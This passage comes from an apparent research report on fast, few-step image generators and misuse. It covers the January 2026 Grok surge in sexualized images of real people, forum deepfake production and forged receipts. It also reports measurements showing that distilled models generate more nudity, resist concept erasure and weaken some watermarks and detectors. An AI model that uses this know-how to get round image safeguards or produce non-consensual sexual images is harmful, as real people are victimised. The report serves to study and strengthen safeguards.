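The forum offers some signs that speed matters to people who make sexual fakes. Of the two guides that circulated there, the one on video was a general tutorial for an open model called Wan, and much of it explains how to cut the time for a clip from 50 minutes to 5 on a home computer. Volunteers, known as "wizards", make fakes for people who lack the skill. One of them told requesters to post a photograph, choose from three effects and wait for the result before asking again. For a volunteer with a queue and one graphics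 card, a tenfold speed-up could mean many more victims. The evidence is stronger for video than for pictures, because requests hardly pile up when a picture takes only five seconds to make.

Some people involved don't need their own model. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, 2026) describes skilled users on 4chan sharing 156 LoRAs of 141 female celebrities, while less skilled users on Reddit exchanged links to 54 commercial "nudification" apps.

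### The Grok surge of January 2026

The best-documented jump in sexual fakes happened on X within days. On December 29, 2025, X offered users a feature that let them alter real photographs with Grok, according to The Independent. Two days later, Elon Musk, who owns X, posted a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million in the next nine, about 14 times as many.

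Two groups estimated how many were sexual. For the New York Times, Conger and colleagues ran two AI models on 525,000 of the images, one to find women and one to judge whether the image was sexual, then checked a selection by hand. Their cautious minimum was 41%, or 1.8 million images. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period and estimated the share at 65%, or about 3 million.

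Much of the gap comes from different definitions. The Times counted only women, while the Center included men and children and counted anyone in underwear, swimwear or a sexual position. Neither checked whether the people pictured had consented. The Center's estimate of 23,000 sexualized images of children is extrapolated from 101 images in its sample. Given sampling error, the true number could be between about 19,000 and 28,000, and that range doesn't account for any mistakes in judging age.

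The switch to paid access on January 8 or 9 reduced the number of images significantly, and X announced further limits the following week. After these changes, between February 19 and March 27, Fontana and colleagues collected about 2 million public conversations with Grok and examined the 50,041 in which it had made an image that was still available. A model picked out likely cases, and a person reviewed each one. In 1,526 conversations, or 3.05%, a user had explicitly asked for a sexual image of a real person and Grok had produced one. The share is 2.94% without the 57 requests in which users presented themselves as the person in the picture.

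The restrictions can't account for the whole drop in the share of sexual images from 65% to 3%, because the two studies counted differently. The Center counted every picture of a person in swimwear, whereas Fontana and colleagues required an explicit request and a matching result. Some of the drop is probably real, since X had banned the most common kind of request. But the abuse continued throughout the five weeks, and on one day the share exceeded 6%.

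As on the forums, a few people were responsible for many of the cases. Fontana and colleagues traced the 1,526 cases to 839 users, about 4.2% of everyone who had asked Grok for an image. The nine most active users accounted for a fifth of the cases.

At the end of December, X put photo editing in front of its users, Musk advertised it, and each result appeared in public, where others could copy the idea. None of these accounts attributes the surge to faster generation. The episode shows that access and publicity can increase the number of sexual fakes many times over within days. It can't show that speed has no effect, because nobody varied generation speed.

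Cheap generation may still have made the feature possible. At Prodia's prices for FLUX.1, 4.4 million images would cost $88,000 with the slow model and $11,000 with the four-step version. Editing usually costs more, but a company of xAI's size could have afforded either. The saving becomes important for larger services. People make 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools, which would cost $80 million at the slow model's price and $10 million at the four-step version's. Real costs are lower than retail prices, but a difference of that size could determine whether a company offers images for free.

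Marsh, writing for the research group AlgorithmWatch in *Sexualized images on X*, reports that the problem of non-consensual sexual images on X goes far beyond Grok, and that X blocked the group's attempt to study it. Outsiders therefore have trouble measuring how far the problem extends.

### Forged receipts and notices

Image generators can also produce false evidence for a payment or a claim, such as a restaurant receipt, a photograph of a damaged parcel or a screenshot of a bank transfer. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews what was publicly known by October 2026 and cites Chinese press reports from that April on fabricated company notices and altered pictures of identity documents. But it concludes that public reports can't measure how common such misuse is, and that a low price shows only how easily people can use a model.

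Supply matters more directly for fraud than for political pictures, since a fraudster can send a different fake receipt to each of a thousand companies. The victim can also easily block the fraud by checking the bank record instead of the picture. For most of these forgeries, readable text matters more than speed, and the fastest student models are the worst at rendering it. A few-step model may therefore be a poor choice for forging an invoice but a reasonable one for faking a photograph of a dented car.

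### Why nobody can credit the rise to speed

A count of reported fakes combines several quantities:

reported fakes = fakes in circulation × chance that someone reports one × chance that the report identifies it as AI-made

Reports of AI-made pictures on X grew 3.6-fold between 2023 and 2025. That could mean 3.6 times as many fakes, or twice as many fakes with a reporting rate 1.8 times as high. Community Notes expanded during those years, and its contributors learned to ask chatbots whether a picture was real. Both changes would raise the count. Better generators would lower it, because newer fakes are harder to recognize. Nobody has measured these effects well enough to correct the count for them.

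Even with a perfect count of fakes, the increases would have several possible causes, because each event that preceded them changed more than one thing at once.

| Event | What changed | What rose at about the same time | Was generation faster? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release of Flux, August 2024 | Quality, customization and speed | Celebrity model variants on Civitai | In one version |
| GPT-4o images in free ChatGPT, April 2025 | Quality, editing and free access | Notes on AI-made pictures on X | Not the stated reason |
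| Photo editing with Grok, December 2025 | Editing, publicity and public posting | Images that Grok posted | No change reported |

Researchers could separate these causes if they knew which model had made each fake, but incident reports rarely include this information. Chrysidis and colleagues found that only 9.5% of the notes on AI-made pictures mention a specific AI system. Some of those mentions refer to the chatbot that a contributor used to check the picture, so even fewer notes name the generator. Wu and colleagues attribute an incident to a particular generator only when a source confirms it.

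Almost nobody records the number of steps used to generate a fake image. A picture from SDXL with 50 steps and one from its four-step student both count as SDXL pictures, if anyone identifies the model at all. Data on the growth in deepfakes therefore can't show whether few-step generation is dangerous or harmless, because they don't distinguish few-step models from slow ones.

### How a study could isolate speed

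A company that hosts an image generator could run the cleanest test. It would give every user the same few-step model, so that the pictures were equally good, but make a random half wait as long as a slow model would take. To separate time from money, it could also vary the number of free images:

| | Few free images | Many free images |
|---|---|---|
| **Delayed results** | Group A | Group B |
| **Immediate results** | Group C | Group D |

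Comparing C with A, and D with B, would show the effect of speed. Comparing B with A, and D with C, would show the effect of a larger free allowance. The company would leave its safety filter on and count the users in each group who had at least one request blocked as an attempt to create a sexual or deceptive image of a real person. This would measure attempted misuse without delivering the blocked images.

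Such a test needs many users, because most people never try to misuse a generator. A standard formula gives the number required in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two rates, p₁ and p₂:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

If 4.2% of users with delayed results attempted misuse, an experiment would need about 9,800 users per group to detect a rise of one fifth, to 5.04%. Fontana and colleagues found the same 4.2% rate among people who asked Grok for images. If the starting rate were only 0.5%, detecting a rise of one fifth would take about 86,000 users per group. A large service could recruit either number within days.

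The company should also compare the effect on blocked requests with the effect on ordinary ones. If immediate results raised both by 30%, speed would increase misuse in proportion to ordinary use. If ordinary requests rose by 30% and blocked ones stayed level, the result would support what some authors have so far had to assume, that access can widen without more misuse.

People who plan serious abuse may avoid a monitored service and run an open model at home, where no company can assign them a waiting time. For them, researchers could use the release dates of few-step students. Some model families gained a fast version months or years before others did, so a study could compare the change in misuse before and after each release with the change in families that had no fast version yet:

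log(misuse of family m in month t) = aₘ + bₜ + β × fastₘₜ

Here aₘ accounts for differences in popularity between families, bₜ accounts for growth common to all of them, and "fast" is 1 once a family has a few-step version and 0 before. The effect of speed is a factor of e^β. Suppose monthly downloads of add-ons depicting real people rose from 10,000 to 18,000 in a family that gained a fast version, and from 5,000 to 7,500 in one that did not. Downloads grew by factors of 1.8 and 1.5, so the estimated effect of the fast version is a factor of 1.8/1.5 = 1.2, or a 20% increase.

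The data for a first attempt at answering this question may already exist. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) analyzes more than 40 million images, with their metadata, that users posted to Civitai in 2023 and 2024. Such metadata often include the model and the number of steps. But Civitai bans sexual pictures of real people. To study those, researchers would have to count downloads of add-ons on Civitai and collect the pictures from forums, where the number of steps is usually missing.

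This second design depends on assumptions that the experiment avoids. Developers tend to distill popular models first, and if a model family was already growing faster than the rest, its fast version would look more harmful than it is. Users might also switch from a slow family to a fast one, which would raise one count and lower the other without adding any fakes. Researchers would therefore also need to track the total across all families. They should count victims separately from images, because someone with a fast model may make 50 images of the same person where they once made 5.

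## Do safeguards still work when an image takes one to four steps?

Some safeguards still work, but others weaken. In the most direct test so far, few-step models produced nudity more often than the models they were distilled from, and the usual methods for removing it from a model's weights left more of it in the few-step models. Good detectors of AI-made pictures lose little accuracy on the few-step models that researchers have tried. Nobody appears to have published a test of whether watermarks survive distillation to fewer steps.

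Whether a safeguard still works depends partly on where it acts. Distillation usually retrains only the denoising network, not the text encoder that processes the prompt or the decoder that produces the pixels. A separate filter can therefore run unchanged, while a safeguard inside the denoising network is more likely to be altered.

These results are relevant to two claims from impact statements. Liu and colleagues wrote that their student models largely inherit their risks from the teacher model, and Wang and colleagues wrote that countermeasures still fully apply to their four-step reflow models.

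### Nudity from teachers and students

In *Haste Makes Waste?*, Lior Ziv and Mahmood Sharif of Tel Aviv University compared two slow models with their four-step students, which were made by quite different kinds of distillation. SD3.5 Turbo, the official student of Stability AI's open model SD3.5 Large, was made with ADD. Ziv and Sharif trained the FLUX.1 dev student themselves, using a consistency method in which the student is trained to cover the same distance in one long step as in two shorter ones.

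They took 1,000 sexually explicit prompts from an existing research collection and generated five images per prompt with each model. Two programs then screened the images. NudeNet checks for exposed body parts, and SD-Checker, a filter that came with earlier versions of Stable Diffusion, compares the whole image with a list of unsafe concepts.

| Model | Steps | NudeNet: pictures flagged | NudeNet: prompts with at least one of five flagged | SD-Checker: pictures flagged | SD-Checker: prompts with at least one of five flagged |
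|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5 Large | 28 | 24.3% | 52.4% | 54.2% | 81.5% |
| SD3.5 Turbo | 4 | 32.3% | 58.7% | 66.5% | 86.7% |
| FLUX.1 dev | 50 | 25.6% | 55.7% | 61.1% | 85.7% |
| Four-step student of FLUX.1 dev | 4 | 32.8% | 63.9% | 70.7% | 90.2% |

The rate measured with NudeNet rose by 33% in the first pair and 28% in the second. New explicit training data is unlikely to have caused the second increase, because Ziv and Sharif filtered explicit pictures out of the student's training photographs.

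Both teacher models could already generate nudity, so their students inherited the ability, but the students generated it more often from the same prompts. The study didn't include a student trained by distribution matching, the method Liu and colleagues use, so it doesn't show that their students behave this way.

If a company offers the model to the public with a filter that catches 90% of nude pictures, about 24 per 1,000 would get through with SD3.5 Large and 32 with the Turbo version, because Turbo produces more of them.

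For someone who wants such pictures, the Turbo version's speed matters much more than its higher rate of flagged pictures. SD3.5 Large uses guidance, so its 28 steps take 56 network passes, and it needs about 230 passes for each picture that NudeNet flags. The Turbo version needs about 12. Most of this 19-fold reduction comes from using 14 times fewer passes per picture, and the higher rate contributes a factor of only 1.33.

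Over five tries, the students' relative disadvantage on NudeNet also falls, to 12% and 15%, although the gap in the FLUX pair grows slightly in percentage points, from 7.2 to 8.2. A person who tries five times will get a flagged picture from either teacher for more than half of these prompts.

Ziv and Sharif also ran the slow models with fewer steps, leaving their weights unchanged. Cutting FLUX.1 dev from 50 steps to 16 raised its NudeNet rate from 25.6% to 28.1%. Cutting SD3.5 Large from 28 to 16 raised it only from 24.3% to 24.9%, which could be chance. Across the four models they tried, two of them with safeguards, 14 of 16 measurements went up. Skipping steps therefore seems to have some effect by itself. But 16 steps is far from four, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the students' increase comes from fewer steps and how much from retraining.

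There are several reasons not to treat "students are less safe" as a law:

- The official four-step model, FLUX.1 schnell, had a slightly lower NudeNet rate than FLUX.1 dev, 23.5% against 25.6%. Its developer has not disclosed which teacher it used, so Ziv and Sharif left it out of the main comparison. That leaves two clean pairs.
- They ran their FLUX student at a guidance scale of 5 and its teacher at 3.5. These prompts asked for nudity, so the stronger guidance may account for part of the gap.
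- For violence, the results point both ways. A different checker flagged 62.3% of pictures from SD3.5 Large and only 56.4% from its student, but 54.6% from FLUX.1 dev and 59.7% from its student.
- Programs did all the judging. If a student's pictures are simply easier for NudeNet to read, some of the increase is a measurement effect.

### Erasing a concept from the weights

Concept erasure edits a model so that it stops drawing something, whatever the prompt. Many methods build on Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), which reverses the guidance formula so that the model learns to move away from the unwanted word:

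target = v(no prompt) − η × (v(concept) − v(no prompt))

A frozen copy of the model supplies the two velocities on the right, and η sets how strongly the edited model should avoid the concept. EraseAnything, a newer method for flow models, puts the edit in a LoRA and also reduces the network's attention to the unwanted word. UCE calculates a direct change to the layers that process the text, without training the model.

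Ziv and Sharif applied all three to the teachers and the students. The table gives NudeNet's rates on the same explicit prompts.

| Erasure method | SD3.5 Large | SD3.5 Turbo | FLUX.1 dev | Its four-step student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3% | 32.3% | 25.6% | 32.8% |
| ESD | 8.2% | 15.0% | 5.7% | 8.4% |
| EraseAnything | 14.8% | 29.9% | 8.2% | 16.3% |
| UCE | 18.5% | 22.5% | 21.1% | 27.8% |

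Every student still produces more nudity than its teacher after the same treatment, but the students also started from a higher rate. Measured by the share of nudity removed, the loss of effectiveness is clear for some methods and models, and small or absent for others. EraseAnything removed 39% from SD3.5 Large but only 7% from the Turbo version. ESD removed 78% from FLUX.1 dev and 74% from its student, so most of the remaining gap in that pair existed before treatment. UCE removed a slightly larger share from SD3.5 Turbo than from its teacher.

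A developer could instead erase the concept from the teacher before distillation, hoping the student inherits the safeguard. Ziv and Sharif tried this with EraseAnything on the FLUX pair. They also trained the erasure LoRA on each teacher and attached it to the student. Neither approach made a student as safe as the erased teacher, although attaching the teacher's LoRA came closest.

### Why students are harder to edit

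Ziv and Sharif tested one possible explanation, that training for speed and training for safety push the weights in opposite directions. They calculated how each kind of training would change the same weights and compared the changes using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The averages stayed within 0.016 of zero, so erasing nudity does not seem to require undoing the speed-up.

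They found two other differences. The more heavily distilled students are fragile, in the sense that a small nudge changes their predictions a lot:

sensitivity = change in predicted velocity / size of the nudge

SD3.5 Turbo was 1.8 times as sensitive as its teacher to small changes in the noisy image and 2.3 times as sensitive to small changes in the weights. FLUX.1 schnell was more than four times as sensitive as FLUX.1 dev to both. Fine-tuning a more sensitive model is more likely to go wrong, because each small update can have large side effects.

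The other difference comes from guidance. ESD depends on the concept direction, d = v(concept) − v(no prompt). When distillation builds guidance into a student, the student's prediction for a prompt becomes roughly what the teacher would give after guidance:

student's v(concept) ≈ v(no prompt) + ω × d

If the student's prediction without a prompt stayed the same, its concept direction would be ω × d, which points the same way as d but is longer. But distillation doesn't directly train that prediction, so it can drift and change where the direction points as well. For the word "nudity", the average similarity between the directions in SD3.5 Turbo and its teacher was 0.30, an angle of about 73 degrees. For FLUX.1 schnell and FLUX.1 dev it was 0.07, or 86 degrees, so the two directions were nearly perpendicular. An erasure method that relies on the student's direction is therefore using the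 wrong one.

The explanation has gaps, and Ziv and Sharif present it as a diagnosis rather than a full causal account. Raising the guidance scale of FLUX.1 dev from 1 to 3.5 made its concept direction 3.6 times as long, about what the formula predicts. But turning guidance off during erasure, which should have helped, raised the share of the FLUX student's pictures that were flagged from 16.3% to 26.3%. That student was also barely more fragile than its teacher, yet EraseAnything left twice as much nudity in it as in the teacher.

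### A repair for few-step models

Ziv and Sharif used the diagnosis to design DICE, an erasure method for models that have already been distilled. DICE keeps ESD's target and EraseAnything's attention penalty but changes two parts of the training.

Older methods train on half-finished pictures from the model's own runs. A four-step run produces few of these, and most are very noisy, where the concept direction is most distorted. DICE adds a random level of noise to a finished picture from the student and trains on the result, so training covers all noise levels equally. It also penalizes the edited model for departing from the original student's predictions. The standard flow target, picture − noise, would instead move the student away from what it learned during distillation.

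| Model | NudeNet before DICE | NudeNet after DICE | SD-Checker before DICE | SD-Checker after DICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5 Turbo | 32.3% | 3.2% | 66.5% | 43.1% |
| FLUX.1 schnell | 23.5% | 4.6% | 56.2% | 26.9% |
| Four-step student of FLUX.1 dev | 32.8% | 5.3% | 70.7% | 42.2% |

The edit takes about five minutes on one H100 chip, or 17 cents at $2 an hour, and reduces picture quality only slightly. Expense is therefore probably not a good reason to release an unprotected student. The protection is partial, though. SD-Checker still flagged 43% of the pictures from SD3.5 Turbo. For 75% of the prompts, it flagged at least one picture in five tries. Of the prompts designed to get around erasure, 12% to 50% still produced nudity, compared with 73% to 94% on the unprotected students. Ziv and Sharif advise developers to treat erasure as one of several safeguards.

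DICE leaves less nudity in SD3.5 Turbo than ESD leaves in SD3.5 Large. However, DICE was not applied to the slower teacher models, and an equally careful method designed for them might leave even less.

Researchers disagree about which pictures to train on. *OPSD-Erase* (2026), which reports good results on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and Z-Image, trains the edited model on the states it reaches while generating. When Ziv and Sharif tried this in DICE, nudity fell further in two of their three few-step models, but picture quality dropped in all three. *Score Forgetting Distillation* (2024) erases and distills in one training process, using a teacher and a critic much like DMD's. Its tests on small collections of labeled pictures fit the finding that erasure and distillation need not conflict. *Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) also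 addresses erasure in distilled models, so developers should soon have more than one method available.

None of this work measures deception, and erasure is better suited to blocking nudity. A program can detect nudity from the picture alone, but a picture of a minister accepting an envelope is deceptive only because of the claim someone attaches to it, and the same picture could illustrate a satirical article. A developer could erase that minister's face from the model, but this would also block the satire and would not protect anyone else.

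### Detectors

In *Reduce the Artifact Bias for More Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared their detector with nine others on a collection that includes several few-step models. SD-Turbo and SDXL-Turbo are adversarial students, and LCM (latent consistency model) is a student made by consistency training. Each cell below gives accuracy on a slow model, then on a fast relative, where guessing would score about 50%.

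| Detector | Stable Diffusion 1.5 → its LCM version | Stable Diffusion 2 → SD-Turbo | SDXL → SDXL-Turbo | SDXL → its LCM version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 75.1 → 70.0 | 58.5 → 52.8 | 53.5 → 52.8 | 53.5 → 54.3 |
| DRCT | 96.3 → 91.2 | 94.9 → 93.4 | 96.2 → 92.9 | 96.2 → 95.0 |
| AlignedForensics | 99.9 → 99.7 | 99.6 → 99.7 | 90.2 → 89.4 | 90.2 → 90.0 |
| DDA, smaller version | 99.0 → 95.9 | 98.3 → 97.9 | 98.0 → 94.8 | 98.0 → 98.2 |
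| Li and colleagues, middle version | 98.8 → 98.9 | 98.6 → 98.9 | 99.0 → 98.7 | 99.0 → 99.2 |

The best detectors lose almost no accuracy on few-step images, while others lose up to about 6 points. A drop in overall accuracy can understate how many more fakes a detector misses. If half the test pictures are real and the detector is equally accurate on those in both tests, its whole loss comes from the fakes. DRCT's drop from 96.3% to 91.2% would then mean that it misses about 10 more fakes in every 100.

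The decoder may explain why some detectors still work so well on few-step images. AlignedForensics is trained on real photographs passed through an image model's decoder, so it detects traces that the decoder leaves. A distilled model that keeps its teacher's decoder should leave the same traces. DRCT is trained on photographs that a diffusion model has rebuilt, which ties it more closely to the denoising process that distillation changes. DDA doesn't fully fit this pattern, since it is also trained on decoded photographs but still loses about 3 points on two of the fast models.

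Moving from a test collection to pictures found online reduces detection performance far more. DRCT's average falls from 90.5% on this collection to 55.1% and 51.6% on two sets of online pictures, barely better than guessing. The strongest version from Li and colleagues falls from 99.4% to 92.2% and 95.9%. A platform worried about fakes would gain more from a detector that works well on online pictures than from one tuned to few-step models.

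Detectors that need no training on fakes can work on one generator's pictures and fail on another's. In *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?*, Zhou and Wang (2026) tested one that adds slight noise to a picture and measures how much an image-recognition network's description of it changes. They scored it by AUROC, the chance that the detector ranks a random fake as more suspicious than a random real picture. At one noise setting, it scored 0.93 on pictures from BigGAN, an older generator, but 0.41 on those from Stable Diffusion 1.5, which is worse than chance. Changing how the software resized pictures moved another detector's BigGAN score from 0.91 to 0.53. Zhou and Wang tested no few-step models, but their results show why a detector needs separate testing on each kind of generator.

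On this evidence, Wang and colleagues were right that detection still applies to few-step images. Their claim that it applies "fully" holds only for the best detectors, and only on fast models from 2023. Li and colleagues' comparison doesn't include newer models such as FLUX.2 klein or Z-Image-Turbo.

### Watermarks

A watermark can be added at several points in making an image, and distillation affects some of these more than others. The simplest kind is a pattern that a separate program adds to the finished image, so the number of steps doesn't affect it.

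Stable Signature changes the decoder so that every picture it produces carries a mark. If a student keeps that decoder, its pictures should carry the mark too, whether they took one step or 50. A developer could also train the generator itself to produce marked pictures, as in *Learning to Watermark in the Latent Space of Generative Models* (2026), but it is harder to predict whether a faster student would keep that mark. A student that learns only from the teacher's pictures might learn the mark too, while one that also trains against a discriminator with real photographs might lose it, because real photographs have no mark and the discriminator could treat it as a sign of a fake.

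Watermarks in the starting noise are the most likely to depend on the number of steps. *OSI* (2026) describes two main families. Tree-Ring hides a pattern of rings in the noise's frequencies. Gaussian Shading encodes a message in the signs of the noise values, repeating each bit many times. To read either watermark, software runs the generator backward from the image to estimate the starting noise, then looks for the pattern.

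Running a few-step model backward raises three difficulties. A forward step adds h × v(start) to the starting point, where h is the length of the step. To undo it, the software knows only the end point and has to subtract h × v(end) instead. The error is:

error = h × (v(start) − v(end))

The two velocities are almost equal for small steps but can differ greatly when a step covers a quarter of the path or all of it. Some students, including DMD2's, also add fresh random noise between steps, so the starting noise alone no longer determines the picture. The slow teacher can't always stand in for the student, because distribution matching lets the two turn the same noise into different pictures. Students that follow the teacher's paths, as in reflow, should be easier to read this way.

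Repeating each bit in the starting noise can make up for a lot of error. Suppose the software recovers only 60% of the noise's signs correctly, when guessing would give 50%. If the noise holds 65 copies of each bit, a majority vote still gets each bit right about 95% of the time. A poor estimate of the starting noise may therefore be good enough, but someone would have to test this on real few-step images.

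Newer ways of reading these marks could help. *OSI* and *FARI* (2026) estimate the starting noise in a single backward step, which makes reading faster but doesn't show whether it works on pictures generated in one step. *SERUM* (2026) adds a mark to the starting noise and trains a small detector to recognize it in the finished picture, with no backward steps. A developer could train such a detector on a student model's own pictures, so the method is promising for few-step models.

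A watermark that works on one image model may work less well on another, even when both take many steps. *Detection Limits and Statistical Separability of Tree Ring Watermarks* (2025) compares FLUX.1 dev with Stable Diffusion 2.1. The starting noise was easier to recover from FLUX when the pictures were unaltered, but detection on FLUX became much worse after they were changed. The paper attributes this to differences in the models' design and training. FLUX.1 dev has guidance built in but takes many steps, so few-step generation doesn't explain the result. The result suggests that an author should test a watermark on the new model before recommending it.

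### When the model runs on a personal device

Most safeguards depend on someone other than the user controlling the software. A company that hosts a model sees each prompt, can check each picture before delivering it and can close an account. When someone downloads the weights and runs them at home, no provider sees the prompt.

| Safeguard | On a hosted service | With downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
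| Filters on prompts and pictures | The provider runs them | The user decides whether to run them |
| Concept erasure | The provider chooses the weights | The user chooses which version to download |
| Watermarks and provenance records | The provider adds them | They depend on the user's software |
| Usage rules | The provider can watch for violations | The developer has to find out about violations some other way |
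| Detectors | The site where the picture appears can run them | The same |

Detectors are an exception because they don't need the cooperation of the person who made the picture. Provenance records, which are signed information about a file's origin, can also help without that cooperation if they are attached to genuine photographs. A newsroom can sign its own pictures, for example, although a missing record doesn't prove that a picture is fake.

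An image generator that runs on a personal device can still have safeguards. A phone maker that builds one into its own app can include filters and watermarks, and most people will leave them in place. Safeguards are hardest to keep in place when anyone can download the weights and run them in software of their choice. *Secure and Efficient Watermarking for Latent Diffusion Models in Model Distribution Scenarios* (2025) addresses watermarks for models that developers hand over to users. Its experiments use 25 steps both to generate images and to read the watermarks, so they don't test few-step models.

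Few-step generation doesn't create this problem, since slow models have run on home computers for years. It may enlarge it by making home use more pleasant. Someone who once chose a hosted service because their own computer took a minute per picture has less reason to do so when it takes a few seconds. The effect on safeguards would be:

share of harmful attempts blocked = share made on hosted services × share of those that providers block

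Faster generation could weaken safeguards by moving harmful attempts away from hosted services, and a test of the safeguards themselves would miss this. In an invented example, if providers block 90% of the harmful attempts made on their services, and the share of attempts made there falls from 60% to 40%, the overall share blocked falls from 54% to 36%, even though the filters work as well as before. The real shift could be close to zero if people with harmful plans already avoid hosted services.

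Licences have a similar limit. A developer can forbid deceptive or abusive uses, but the model will still run for someone who ignores the licence. To enforce it, the developer has to discover the violation, identify the person and take legal action. The threat of legal action can influence a company that builds a product on the model, because the company is easy to identify and has money to lose, but it has much less influence on an anonymous person at home.

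Developers can also keep a fast model's weights private. This protects little if the slow teacher is already public, because a skilled person can train a student for somewhere between $50 and a few thousand dollars. Similarly, erasure protects people who use the edited student, but anyone can choose an unedited version if one is available. Erasure therefore does the most good when a developer applies it before the first public release and checks the few-step version separately.

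## What do academic benchmarks show about misuse?

Academic benchmarks compare image models on a fixed task, but they show very little about misuse. They measure how closely a set of pictures resembles real photographs, how accurately a picture matches its prompt and how much people are likely to like it. These scores alone don't support the warnings about disinformation that some authors base on better pictures, or the reassurance that others offer by saying they tested a method only on public research datasets.

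### What the usual scores measure

The most common score is FID, often on ImageNet, where the user picks one of 1,000 category labels instead of typing a prompt. Researchers typically generate 50,000 pictures, and the image-recognition network, called Inception, gives 2,048 numbers for each. If μ is the average of these numbers and Σ their covariance, which records how much they vary and how they vary together, then:

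FID = ‖μ_real − μ_generated‖² + Tr(Σ_real + Σ_generated − 2(Σ_real Σ_generated)^½)

Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. If the network gave only one number per picture, FID would be the squared difference between the two averages plus the squared difference between the two standard deviations. With an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2 for real pictures, and 5.5 and 1.5 for generated ones, FID would be 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5.

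FID measures a whole set of images, so it doesn't show how good the best one is, which is what matters to someone who wants a single fake.

GenEval tests whether a picture contains what its prompt describes. Its six tasks cover single objects, pairs of objects, counting, colors, positions and matching each color to the right object. *ORCA* (Hemmat, Vali Sanian and colleagues, 2026) generated four pictures for each of GenEval's 553 prompts, 2,212 in total. HPSv2 uses a program that predicts which pictures people will prefer. Its prompts cover anime, concept art, paintings and photographs, and the first three have little to do with passing a picture off as real.

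| What a reader would need to know about misuse | The closest these benchmarks come |
|---|---|
| Do people believe the picture? | FID compares generated pictures with real ones, but a program does the comparing |
| Can the model depict a particular person? | ImageNet has categories for scuba divers and bridegrooms, but none for individuals |
| Who can use the model? | Nothing; open models and closed services appear in the same rankings |
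| What does a usable fake cost? | GenEval estimates how often a picture contains the right objects |
| Would anyone want to make one? | Nothing |

### FID can mislead even about quality

Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, tested FID by training image models directly to improve their scores. Researchers had long considered this impractical because a reliable score requires tens of thousands of pictures, and a training program handles perhaps a thousand at a time. The team kept a running average of the features of recent pictures, calculated the score from it and adjusted the model using only the current batch.

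They also built a broader score, FDr⁶, which repeats the comparison with six recognition networks and divides each result by the result for real photographs, so real photographs score 1. The table shows both scores for the smallest version of a one-step ImageNet model. Lower scores are better.

| Pictures | FID | FDr⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs from ImageNet's validation set | 1.68 | 1.00 |
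| The original one-step model | 3.31 | 13.70 |
| The model after training on Inception, the network behind FID | 0.81 | 10.81 |
| The model after training on SigLIP, a newer network | 7.71 | 5.85 |
| The model after deliberately excessive training on Inception-based scores | 2.09 | 50.66 |

Real photographs score above zero because FID compares them with a different set of real photographs, those used for training. The model with the best FID did not make the best pictures. Yang and colleagues found better-formed objects in pictures from models trained on newer networks, including the one with an FID of 7.71. The pictures in the last row had unnatural colors and obvious flaws, yet their FID was better than the original model's.

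FID can also exaggerate what a model gains from being converted to one step. A larger model that used 200 network passes per picture had an FID of 2.59. After training on Inception's features, it used a single pass and its FID improved to 0.77, but its FDr⁶ got slightly worse, rising from 10.73 to 12.86.

An FID lower than that of real photographs is no longer unusual for an image generator. *One-Step Generative Modeling via Training Dynamics Action* (Liang, Huang and Ling, 2026) reports 1.05 for a one-step model. Taken literally, such a score would mean that the model's pictures are more like ImageNet than other real ImageNet photographs are. But when Yang and colleagues asked 17 participants which of two grids of pictures looked better, the participants, who cast 2,929 votes, still chose real photographs more often than pictures from the strongest generator tested. They were comparing grids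 of nine pictures side by side, so the study doesn't show that they would spot a single fake in a news feed.

The problem also affects text-to-image models. When Yin and colleagues removed the distribution-matching part of their method and kept only the discriminator, the FID of their four-step SDXL student improved from 19.32 to 13.77, but its pictures looked worse and followed the prompts less well. The similar FID improvement that the SiD developers got by adding real photographs may therefore overstate how much their pictures improved.

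FDr⁶ measures picture quality more broadly than FID, but neither measures whether a picture would deceive someone. An FDr⁶ score also depends on which six networks researchers choose, and Yang and colleagues say that it should not replace human judgment.

### Tested only on research datasets

Hemmat and colleagues' method, ORCA, adds a training signal that helps a text-to-image model give each object the right color and position. They generate pictures in 50 steps, so it is not a few-step method. In their NeurIPS checklist, they name misleading pictures as a possible harm. As reassurance, they add that they release no trained image models and that they evaluated the method on "established public research datasets and backbones" (a backbone is the underlying network design).

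Withholding the trained models limits what other people can do immediately, but the use of public datasets doesn't, because anyone who adopts ORCA can train on different pictures. The team is releasing its training code under a permissive license, and the method adds less than 7% to the time of each training step and no extra computation when generating a picture. It is unknown whether ORCA would improve a large commercial model, since the biggest model in the experiments has 458 million parameters and the team did not test the method on Stable Diffusion 3 or FLUX.

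In their list of limitations, Hemmat and colleagues also acknowledge that better control over images can make misleading ones easier to produce, so their statement is more careful than the phrase about datasets suggests. Other authors could easily borrow its weak point, the idea that testing on a research dataset confines a method to research.

### From category labels to any prompt

Some papers apply a few-step method to both ImageNet and general text prompts. Yin and colleagues, for example, used DMD2 on small ImageNet pictures and on SDXL, a text-to-image model, and released the code and trained models. The ImageNet results alone would have given a reader no reason to expect a working text-to-image model from the same team on the same day.

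Yang and colleagues also trained SD3.5 Medium, an open text-to-image model with 2.5 billion parameters, to make a picture in one pass instead of 56. They trained one version with 3 million photographs as the reference and another with 60,000 stylized pictures from GPT-4o. The first tended toward photographic pictures and the second toward illustrations, so whoever applies the method can influence the style by choosing the reference pictures. This evidence is weaker than their ImageNet evidence, because the team shows sample pictures only 256 pixels wide and gives no scores for them.

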